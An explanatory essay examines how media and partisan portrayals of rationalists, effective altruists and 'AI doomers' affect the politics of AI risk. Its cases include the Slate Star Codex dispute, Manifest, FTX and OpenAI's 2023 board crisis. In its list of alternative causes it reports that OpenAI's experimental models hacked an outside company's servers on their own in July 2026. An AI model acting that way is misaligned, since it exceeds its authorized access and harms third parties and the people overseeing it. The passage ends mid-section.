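# How press and partisan portrayals of rationalists and "AI doomers" affect the politics of AI risk

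## Who the rationalists are and how a reputation spreads

Many of the early warnings that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered around Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, blogs about better reasoning, and worried about AI long before most people did. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its largest donors fund work on AI risk. Journalists, bloggers and politicians have taken a close interest in how these people live, what they believe and who pays them, and some draw conclusions about AI itself from what they find. This raises the general question of whether the reputation of the people who give a warning can discredit it, and the particular question of whether this has happened to AI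 risk and made politicians less willing to deal with it.

Two pieces from September 2026 drew different conclusions from the overlap between rationalists and people who warn about AI. In a New York Times essay reprinted by the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), a Georgetown computer science professor asked why the heads of AI companies talk so gloomily about their own products. The professor answered that rationalists had shaped their thinking, so their language "does not necessarily mean that they have discovered chilling evidence" of a coming catastrophe. About a week later, a columnist for the American political news site Talking Points Memo discussed the same overlap in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. The columnist found the communities' ideas absurd and was uneasy that so many of the people predicting extinction held them, but would not infer from this that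 "AI is fine".

### The communities

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager in the mid-1990s when he discovered the Extropians, a futurist group who expected technology to bring about a utopia. Much of their hope rested on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Yudkowsky shared this hope at first, but according to Ara, he later came to think that such a machine would be harder to control than the Extropians imagined, and that his peers were not thinking rigorously enough. He taught clear thinking as a way to survive AI, which is why the rationalist movement is about both reasoning and AI.

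*A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) starts in 2006, when Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing Overcoming Bias, a group blog about overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar errors. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and seeded it with a long run of daily posts known as the Sequences. He also wrote a novel-length piece of Harry Potter fan fiction on the same themes, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. Also in 2013, a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, which covered medicine and politics as well as AI. LessWrong declined so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead, but a new team began reviving it in 2017.

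Offline, the community is densest around San Francisco Bay. Some members moved into shared houses there, where talk of AI safety went along with polyamory and psychedelics. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and a sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches the reasoning techniques. Henry Farrell, reviewing a book by the science journalist Adam Becker for Lawfare, calls rationalism "as much a loose community as a way of thought" and says its factions argue ceaselessly online and in person. There is no membership roll, so who counts as a rationalist is often a matter of opinion, and hostile and friendly writers have considerable latitude in deciding whom to include.

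Effective altruism began separately, in academic philosophy. It took its name in 2011, and Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the philosophers who did most to shape it. Its donors fund work on global health and farm animals as well as on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. MacAskill popularized the word "longtermism" for the concern with the far future that leads some members to AI. Many people belong to both communities, but some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. Critics often ignore the difference. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and treat both as parts of a bundle of seven ideologies they call TESCREAL. Effective altruism's own reputation has also suffered from the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's major funders.

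Newspapers are right when they report that the two communities have close ties to the AI industry. DeepMind got its first big investment from Peter Thiel, whom its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had met through Yudkowsky. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence, though Yudkowsky wanted roughly the opposite. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly ran a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not taking alignment (the problem of making AI pursue what humans want) seriously enough. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic's early investors included some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee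 Jaan Tallinn. Donors close to the two communities also support research institutes and think tanks.

But many AI-risk advocates, meaning people who campaign or write about catastrophic AI risk, formed their views outside the rationalist community. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI and later won him a Nobel Prize. In May 2023 he retired from Google to speak more freely. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an MIT conference he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had studied all his life could reason. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, voiced similar fears, and neither man came from the LessWrong community. The same month, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from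 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bill Gates as well as Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the list mixes people with and without rationalist ties.

Outside critics had already begun to put everyone in one camp. An October essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security (2023), compared the fears of "the AI safety people" to science fiction and counted Hinton and Bengio among them.

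### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, where people discussed the collapse they expected when oil production began to fall. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. Writers on climate change also took up the word, for people who think it is too late to act. The rationalists supplied some of the vocabulary themselves. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The term apparently first appeared in a LessWrong comment in 2009, as shorthand among people who liked to express their judgments as numbers.

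The label "AI doomer" reached the press in 2023 as an insult. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* attacked newspapers for spreading "out-of-control panic". That November, just after President Biden's executive order on AI, TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, which more charitably suggested that the doomers might be sincere but that others were exploiting them.

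AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes several views that can get a person called a doomer. One is that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, which many AI researchers and heads of laboratories believe. Another is that extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting, which is Yudkowsky's position. Fatalism, the belief that nothing can help, is common among climate doomers but rare among people who worry about AI. The label also covers a wide range of probability estimates. Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing a reporter he had just met at 99.5%, according to *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* in The New York Times (2025). Hinton has said 10%, 20% and 50% at different times. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, has proposed "AGI-wary" for people between about 2% and 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that,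 but neither these terms nor any others have caught on.

That lack of an alternative partly explains why even fairly sympathetic writers use the hostile word. For a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. The article, excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, calls them doomers throughout, though it notes that many prefer to describe themselves as advocates for AI safety. Readers who know the word only from stories about Berkeley group houses will associate Russell with those stories to some extent.

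### Frames, party cues and spillover

A frame is the angle of a news report. By selecting some facts, it suggests what the problem is and who is to blame, even if the report contains no errors. In *VET*, a framework for sorting public talk about AI, Morris (2026) finds four common narratives in American media: Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. Hype and Doom both describe AI as powerful and improving fast, but differ on whether this is good news. Morris writes that some signatories of the 2023 extinction statement may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* instead framed the statement as self-serving talk from an industry whose products were already doing harm.

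Frames can also attach to people. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a New York Times article of August 2025, Metz described Lighthaven, the Berkeley complex that serves as the rationalists' de facto headquarters. It has stained glass and a building named after Thomas Bayes, the mathematician of probability, and Metz called it a "temple." A week later the blogger ZMD questioned him on the record and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. ZMD complained that Metz had pushed the religious angle so hard that he was editorializing in a news article. Even if every physical detail is accurate, ZMD may have a point, because readers judge a congregation's prophecy differently from a research group's forecast.

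A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what position its supporters should take. When David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", a Republican voter could learn the administration's position without knowing anything about LessWrong. Political scientists have run experiments to measure how strongly such cues move opinion.

Reputational spillover is a change in how people judge a claim or a group because of its association with another group. It is easier to allege than to measure. One of the better measurements comes from Hollywood, where the film industry in the early 1950s shut out about 300 actors, writers and others whom it suspected of communism. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao followed artists' employment in American feature films from 1945 to 1960. Among artists who were not blacklisted, they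 compared the later careers of those who had once worked with someone who was and those who had not. The design is convincing because these colleagues had worked together before the blacklisting, so nobody in the sample had knowingly chosen to work with someone who was blacklisted.

Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010), a summary from Rao's business school, reports that an artist's chances of finding work fell by 13% after even one former co-worker was blacklisted. The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, even though the two jobs are so different that a studio had little reason to think them alike. Commercial success gave no protection. Artists who had appeared in a top-ten film saw their chances fall by 16%, against 10% for similar artists in less successful films. An Oscar helped somewhat, as winners saw a 9% drop.

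*Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets*, a later study of the same industry, found that as the stigma of the blacklist weakened, co-workers came to suffer a larger penalty than the blacklisted artists. The proposed explanation is that employers had learned to correct for their prejudice against blacklisted artists but did not notice their remaining prejudice against the artists' associates. A supplementary experiment on physical disability produced the same pattern.

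How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain, because these studies concern jobs and nobody in them was evaluating an argument. A producer could believe that an actor was innocent and still not hire him, for fear of a boycott. The nearest parallel is probably a senator who privately takes AI risk seriously but does not want to be photographed with Yudkowsky. The studies do not show whether voters find a warning less believable because of who else gives it.

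### What would have to be true

The rationalists' reputation has damaged the politics of AI risk only if coverage ties claims about AI risk to the group, audiences judge those claims differently because of the tie, and politicians act differently as a result. If any of these conditions is not met, the reputation may still be unfair or unpleasant for the people concerned, but it has not changed policy in this way.

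Coverage is the easiest part to check because researchers can read the articles. Measuring audience judgment ideally takes an experiment in which people see the same warning with and without the association with rationalists, or at least polls from before and after a burst of publicity. The effect could go either way, because many people also learn from an unflattering profile, some for the first time, that somebody thinks AI might kill them. Bills, votes and speeches provide a record of political action, but it is hard to infer motives from them. A politician who already opposes regulation will find "doomer" a useful word, so its appearance in a speech does not show that the reputation caused the vote.

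Four other forces could produce the same politics with no help from reputation:

- **Party leaders' cues.** If these drive the division, opinion should split by party after leaders speak, including among people who have never heard of rationalists.
- **Industry money.** Companies and investors fund campaigns. Sacks has started a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. If money is decisive, politicians' positions should follow the spending more closely than they follow press coverage.
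- **Economic grievances.** Morris notes both fear of job loss and a backlash against data centers in the United States. Someone angry about either may want AI restrained without holding any view on extinction.
- **AI incidents.** In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental models hacked an outside company's servers on their own. The essay in Ara, which is no friend of the rationalists, says that this caused widespread alarm.

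Incidents and grievances mostly increase concern, so they could hide a real spillover. Support for regulation might rise but still be lower than it would have been with more respectable messengers. Cues raise a different problem because they can include the reputation itself. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. He told Republicans what to think and insulted the rival camp in the same phrase, so separating the two effects requires a comparison with a cue that omits the insult.

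### When the source matters

It is often reasonable to judge the warning by its source. Hardly any voter can evaluate a technical argument about superintelligence, so expertise is one of the few things most voters have to go on. AI-risk advocates also rely on the standing of the people giving the warning. Hinton told Lovely that the biggest change of recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" now say AI is dangerous, and gave the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as an example.

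If someone would have warned of a danger whether or not it was real, a reader has reason to ignore the warning, but not to think the danger less likely than before hearing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI seriously threatens human survival, and an expert then says that it does. If the expert had a 90% chance of saying so if the threat is real and a 30% chance if it is not, the warning is three times as likely if the threat is real. The odds move from 1:19 to 3:19, and the reader should now put the chance at about 14%. The reader then learns that the expert belongs to a circle whose members all talk this way, and had a 90% chance of giving the warning either way. The warning is therefore no evidence, and the reader should return to 5%. Going below 5% would be justified only if the expert were less likely to give the warning when the threat is real than when it is not.

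The essay that Ara reprinted is partly right. If executives picked up their way of talking from Yudkowsky, their alarm is weak evidence of anything they have seen in the laboratory, and ten such executives are not ten independent witnesses. This reasoning does not apply to Hinton, who says he changed his mind because of what the systems could do. It also does not apply to arguments or experiments that a reader can examine directly, since their quality does not depend on who produced them.

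Character matters more when the speaker is asking for power. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the rationalists of incubating abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters because the community's alumni now want the public's trust on AI. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the leaders of AI companies "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Both are judgments about how people will behave, and past conduct is evidence about that, though weirdness alone is weak evidence. It is a mistake to extend these judgments to a speaker's claim, or to anyone who shares it. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, writes that everyone else in the field is "in effect, a smokescreen" for the core group. By that reasoning, no number of independent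 scientists could ever count as support, because each one would be dismissed as part of the smokescreen.

Conflicts of interest are a fairer target for criticism. Critics charge that the safety movement, some of whose leading donors invested early in Anthropic, promotes regulation that would favor the company. Anthropic answers that effective governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, itself included. The financial tie is a reason to examine which rules the donors' grantees propose and who would gain from them. People who play down the danger deserve the same scrutiny. The essay in Ara presents Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as a model of moderation for saying that science fiction is no use to industry or governments. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang would have a commercial reason to say this whether or not the danger was real.

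## The New York Times on Slate Star Codex and the Guardian on Manifest

Early in 2020 Cade Metz, the Times reporter who would later call Lighthaven a "temple", started work on a profile of Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog, understood that Metz was interested in how early the blog had warned about the coronavirus. But Metz had also discovered Alexander's real surname and planned to print it. Alexander objected that treatment would suffer if patients could read their doctor's daily thoughts about everything, and he was afraid of stalkers. When the Times would not agree to leave the name out, he deleted the blog in June 2020 and replaced it with a single post condemning the paper.

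In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander reported that 513,000 people read that post and that hundreds of them, perhaps thousands, canceled their subscriptions. Metz later wrote that he woke the next morning to a torrent of abuse and that the blog's readers had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

The Times generally prints what it knows unless it has a strong reason not to. The Desk (2020) quoted Corbett, a Times editor, as saying that the paper tries to balance fairness and privacy with its chief goal, "to tell readers what we know". Metz defended the decision to name Alexander at more length in March 2024, when he told ZMD, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, that Alexander was too influential to ignore and that finding his name from the blog had taken less than five minutes. That answer misses part of the objection. Alexander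 was worried that patients who knew him as their doctor would find his blog, and a newspaper article containing his full name would lead them straight to it. The paper had also granted anonymity in roughly similar cases, according to Robby Soave in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*.

The dispute had a partisan side from the start. The conservative Washington Free Beacon covered the deletion in June 2020 as a threatened cancellation, and several well-known critics of cancel culture, including Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, supported Alexander. In January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name, Scott Siskind. The Times published Metz's article a few weeks later.

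### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

The article appeared on February 13, 2021. Metz called the blog erudite, funny and "astoundingly verbose", and quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, on how civil and varied its discussions were. Metz then wrote, "The voices also included white supremacists and neo-fascists." He also connected Alexander with Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, and with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin.

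AI had a small part in the argument. Metz put it last in his opening list of the blog's subjects, after science, medicine, philosophy and politics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, took Metz's central thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Those beliefs were about race, sex and democracy, and neither side of the dispute spent much time on whether AI might kill people.

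The most disputed passage in the Times article concerns Murray. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, noted that Murray had connected race with IQ, and added that another post mentioned Murray's belief that black people are genetically less intelligent. Each statement is true, but the first post was about poverty. Alexander had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old trucker in Kentucky probably could not learn to code, and that a guaranteed basic income would help more. Times readers would naturally assume that the two men agreed about race, but the post gave no grounds for that. Alexander's own summary, that he had agreed "that poverty was bad", slightly understates what he wrote. He also doubted the prospects of the trucker's children, and said only that neither he nor Murray would attribute *all* class differences to heredity.

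ZMD argued to Metz that one can quote a writer on one subject without sharing his other views. Metz agreed, and added that "what I wrote was true". He said that Alexander and his community often danced around the subject of race, and that much of his reporting had not made it into the story. That may be true, but it implies that the conclusion rested on evidence readers never saw.

Metz made a plainer mistake about women in technology. He wrote that the memo for which Google fired James Damore blamed the shortage of women on "biological differences, not anything else". As Reason pointed out, Damore had written that such differences "may in part explain" it. Metz then reported that a reader had noticed similarities between the memo and the blog, which extended the exaggeration to Alexander. Alexander had argued that women lose interest in computing by high school and that his research suggested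 no average difference in ability. But Metz accurately wrote that Alexander had compared "some feminists" to Voldemort. Alexander complained that he had meant a specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that years earlier he had crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it. "Some feminists" is a fair description of such a group, though a careful reporter would have mentioned the crossing-out.

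Soave found little evidence that white supremacists commented on the blog. The best he could see was a link to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher whom white nationalists admire and who had earlier been known mainly for writing about AI. Neoreactionaries did comment there, and Metz had some means of investigating how many there were and whether the blog drew anyone toward them. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested that he test the "gateway" claim against the blog's annual reader survey, which about 7,000 people filled in, or against traffic to right-wing sites. In his article, Metz turned this suggestion into a demand that he "prove statistically which side was right", and he presented Piper as uneasy about quoting critics at all. Piper told ZMD that the advice had been about finding out what was true.

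Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, reduced the article to this argument: influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog has published views on race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. The conclusion does not follow, and Noah Smith argued at Noahpinion that it was also false, because technology companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. Eric Newcomer, one of the article's few defenders among the technology newsletters, replied in Newcomer's *Weekend reading* that rank-and-file employees were irrelevant. He wanted to know where investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel stood on liberal democracy, and thought people were fighting over a blog because those investors would not say. His question seems more pertinent now that many technology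 investors have supported Trump, but Alexander had little connection to those investors. He had exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party, and by his own account he voted for Elizabeth Warren in the 2020 primary and then for Joe Biden.

Yglesias also complained about what Metz left out. Metz mentioned effective altruism only in passing, though Alexander urged readers to give a tenth of their income to the global poor and Yglesias considered this the most radical part of the community's politics. Yglesias thought readers also needed to know about existential risk to understand the rationalists, though he did not find it very enlightening to think about. He added that a critic looking for provocative views on race could have found better material. In one post, Alexander supposed that five million people's tweets for Black Lives Matter had stopped every serving officer from ever again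 harming an unarmed black person, which he estimated would save 2,000 lives. That is 1/2,500 of a life per participant, about what he thought a one-dollar donation to a malaria charity would achieve.

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for the events of June. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, though otherwise severe on Metz, rejects this as conspiratorial because hardly anyone at the Times was thinking about Alexander. It argues that Metz was short of time, knew the community only superficially, and fitted it into a story he already had about technology, race and gender. The deletion probably contributed too, without any malice on Metz's part, because deleting a website to avoid being named gives a reporter reason to wonder what was on it. Asked about the reaction, Metz told Newcomer that anyone who had read the story should "read it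 again".

### The email of 2014

Shortly after the article appeared, Topher Brennan, an internet acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email Alexander had apparently sent him in February 2014. Brennan told Newcomer the screenshots were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment, and when Newcomer asked whether he had said anything about the email elsewhere, he answered "No."

In the email, Alexander explains why he spends time on neoreactionaries. He begins with "HBD", or human biodiversity. Proponents use the term for genetic differences between populations, while critics regard it as a new name for racism. Alexander writes that HBD is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". His first supporting link is to a long post arguing that the gap in measured intelligence between black and white Americans is largely heritable. He asks Brennan never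 to tell anyone, "not even in confidence". He calls neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold" and says he wants to spread the good parts. He also says becoming a reactionary would be stupid, and that he is trying to talk the movement out of monarchy and feudalism.

The email partly changes the assessment of the Murray passage. The post that Metz cited still does not support what readers would infer from it. But if the email is genuine, Alexander privately thought in 2014 that a view close to Murray's was probably at least partly right, and he left this out in 2021 when he objected indignantly to the suggestion that he agreed with Murray about race. He might have changed his mind by then, but he did not say so in his statement. The email also supports Metz on the comments section, because Alexander writes that he is happy to have some neoreactionaries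 there.

Some readers have gone much further. In *The Scott Alexander Email*, segyges annotates the text line by line and concludes that Alexander "takes the exact opposite of the position he believes" in public. The evidence for this is poor. Alexander published a 30,000-word attack on neoreaction, and the private email repeats part of it. In addition, segyges reads a passing joke about modern poetry as a hint that admitting black people to universities had ruined it, which nothing in the email says. The writer is apparently the SE Gyges who called AI safety a sex cult, and argues similarly in both pieces, explaining whatever seems not to fit as concealment.

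### Manifest

Three years later, in June 2024, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston published an article on the same subject in the Guardian. Its headline began "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties" and added that FTX, the exchange he had founded, wanted its $5 million back. The group was Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that owns Lighthaven, which had just hosted Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. According to an attendee's rebuttal in Quillette (2024), Wilson and Winston described such events as "TESCREAL" conferences that had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

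Manifest advertised 57 speakers, including the statistician Nate Silver, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alexander himself. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported that another speaker, Jonathan Anomaly, had written a paper defending eugenics. Richard Hanania, also on the list, had once written for white supremacist outlets and has since disowned that work. The Guardian was therefore right that the organizers had invited people with a record on race. The organizer who made about 40 of the invitations admitted this. He said that he did not endorse every guest's views and found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful, but that he cared whether a speaker had something to add. A few months earlier, he and his colleagues had worried that they had too many controversial names, and had tried to balance them with people known for being warm and kind.

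The rest of the headline is weaker. FTX's bankruptcy estate claimed that its $5 million had helped to buy the hotel that became Lighthaven. Lightcone denied this, and both sides had a financial interest in whether the money was tied to a valuable building. The "racist ties" were that Lightcone had rented its venue to Manifest at a profit. A Lightcone staff member replied that it would rent to almost anyone who paid enough, probably including teams from AI companies that were making the systems more powerful, though he condemned hardly any group's actions more. But he also said that he would have been willing to subsidize Manifest, so Lightcone was not indifferent to the event. The Guardian had to correct at least one factual error, and rationalists online spent more time on the mistakes than on the guest list. Protos, retelling the story for cryptocurrency readers, wrote that the hotel had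 hosted events for "various right-wing fringe groups", which is a poor description of a forecasting conference.

Attendees disagreed about what the event was like. The Quillette writer remembered a mathematics lecture, a lively debate on AI safety and a night market. Another attendee described a tiresome game in which people tested how receptive strangers were to talk of racial differences. This attendee guessed that more than a tenth of those present were curious about human biodiversity, but warned that such guesses are unreliable. Both accounts could easily be right, since about 600 people were there.

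### Taboo speakers and AI risk

The organizer of Manifest defended his guest list by citing Alexander's essay "Rule thinkers in, not out", in which Alexander advises valuing people for their best ideas and ignoring the bad ones. Alexander applied the same principle in the 2014 email, saying that the neoreactionaries' garbage "doesn't matter because I can tune it out". Metz portrayed this tolerance as a weakness in a subculture and, by extension, in Silicon Valley, while Wilson and Winston treated it as complicity. Their evidence was stronger in one way, because an organizer has more control over who speaks than a blogger has over who comments.

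Tolerance of this kind harms people other than the person doing the tuning out. A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank wrote after Manifest that he would normally have loved such a conference, but stayed away because of speakers like Hanania and did not want anyone to associate him with it. This is a small and direct case of reputational spillover in AI policy, because his job is to influence the debate and he kept his distance from people who share many of his concerns. Critics within the community can also make the kind of mistake that Metz made with Murray. The forecaster's first example against Hanania was a provocative essay title that he had misread, and he withdrew it when others pointed this out.

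Neither newspaper's case against the rationalists depended on AI being safe. Metz was writing about Silicon Valley's politics, and Wilson and Winston about money and guests. Manifest was an odd target for anyone who wanted to discredit AI-risk advocates, because its program included a debate between Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Brian Chau, who wanted to speed it up. The sites that discussed the Times article in 2021 mostly used it to argue about other things. Boing Boing (2021) based a story about the harassment of journalists on an old email by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. UnHerd's *Slate Star Codex vs NYT is a battle within the same faith* (2021) called the Times "the Pravda of woke integralism". A writer at the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy considered many of the people in Metz's article "my worst enemies" but would not have treated their ideas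 as Metz did.

Metz himself first connected the community to the credibility of AI risk in August 2025, through religion rather than race. His article on Lighthaven referred to the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I.", and in an audio commentary he called the expectation that AI will soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith". ZMD objected that an uncertain forecast is different from a leap of faith, and that Geoffrey Hinton, whose departure from Google Metz had been the first to report, did not get his fears from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz replied that many equally qualified researchers disagree with Hinton. That is true, but their disagreement does not make Hinton's view religious.

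Bloggers and essayists have kept using the race material longer than politicians have. Duncan was still using it in 2026. David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" has nothing to do with race, and it would be awkward for Sacks to complain about neoreactionaries, since Thiel and Srinivasan, whom Metz held against Alexander, come from Sacks's own side of Silicon Valley. If these two articles damaged the politics of AI risk, they are more likely to have done so among progressives, who had reason to be repelled by the people rationalists associated with. On the right, the Times's hostility had, if anything, earned the rationalists some sympathy.

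## FTX, the OpenAI board and funded advisers in Washington

Sam Bankman-Fried was probably the best-known effective altruist when FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. When he was a student at MIT, William MacAskill had suggested that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity, and he took the advice. After the filing, FTX's customers discovered that about $8 billion of their deposits was missing, much of it lent to his trading firm.

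Some of FTX's money funded work on AI risk. The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, opened in February 2022 and by September had promised about $160 million for work on AI, pandemics and other dangers to the long-term future. The Center for AI Safety, which later organized the 2023 extinction statement, received $6.5 million from FTX, and the bankruptcy estate went to court for an accounting of the money. Bankman-Fried also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the estate later sold that stake for well over $1 billion. In politics he was known mainly as a donor to Democrats. A super PAC he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics and lost the primary.

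Some journalists disliked this spending before anyone suspected fraud. A month before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described millions of dollars going to political committees and funds concerned with "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction".

After the collapse, critics offered two explanations of what had gone wrong. The first was that Bankman-Fried's ethics were a pretense. He told Vox that his talk of ethics was "this dumb game we woke westerners play", and The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* took this as proof that his commitment was disingenuous. The second was that he took his ethics too seriously. New Humanist, writing after a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, blamed the habit of reasoning by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability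 and choosing the action with the highest total. The two explanations are hard to combine, because if he was pretending, his crimes are little evidence of where sincere belief leads.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was more or less willing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so after ten rounds it is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. The bet is a poor summary of what the movement taught, since MacAskill warned in a book that August that calculations which justify doing harm for the greater good are almost never correct in practice. There is a stronger case against the movement's leaders, because Time reported in March 2023 that former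 colleagues had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before.

Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism for the scandal to change. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed more than 6,000 American adults in early 2022. Many said they had heard of effective altruism, but after checking whether they could say what it was, the researchers estimated that 6.7% of adults knew of it by a lenient standard and 2.6% by a strict one. Even if the scandal had doubled the larger figure, more than 85% of adults would still not have known the term. Nor did effective altruism become taboo among people who did know of it. A Harvard student told the New Yorker in early 2023 that it was "a huge trend on campus", and a year later a New Humanist article described most of the community as still not very controversial. Any damage was probably greatest among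 reporters, donors and political staff, who followed the story closely and had some influence over what happened next.

### The OpenAI board

On November 17, 2023, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

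Because the directors said little about why they voted against Altman, others attributed the decision to effective altruism. Two of the four who voted against him had ties to the movement: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of one of its main charities. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The Wall Street Journal wrote in a headline that a "fervent belief" had fueled the blowup. Even Jaan Tallinn, one of the chief donors to AI safety, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" were.

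Later accounts mostly concern honesty. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review for the company and blamed a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast that May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

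Effective altruism may still have had some influence. Directors who worry about catastrophe will take false statements about safety processes more seriously than other directors, and Toner had annoyed Altman with a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. But a board of any philosophy might dismiss a chief executive it believed was lying to it. The EA explanation is also easy to extend to people with weak links to the movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written that Sutskever attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop in 2015, and a determined critic could use that to count him as a third effective altruist. By the time Toner spoke, the story of a coup by effective altruists had been circulating for six months.

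### Politico on Horizon and RAND

On October 13, 2023, a month before Altman's removal, Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" by Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government or think tanks. Politico had already run a piece by Laurie Clarke on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping the British government's AI plans.

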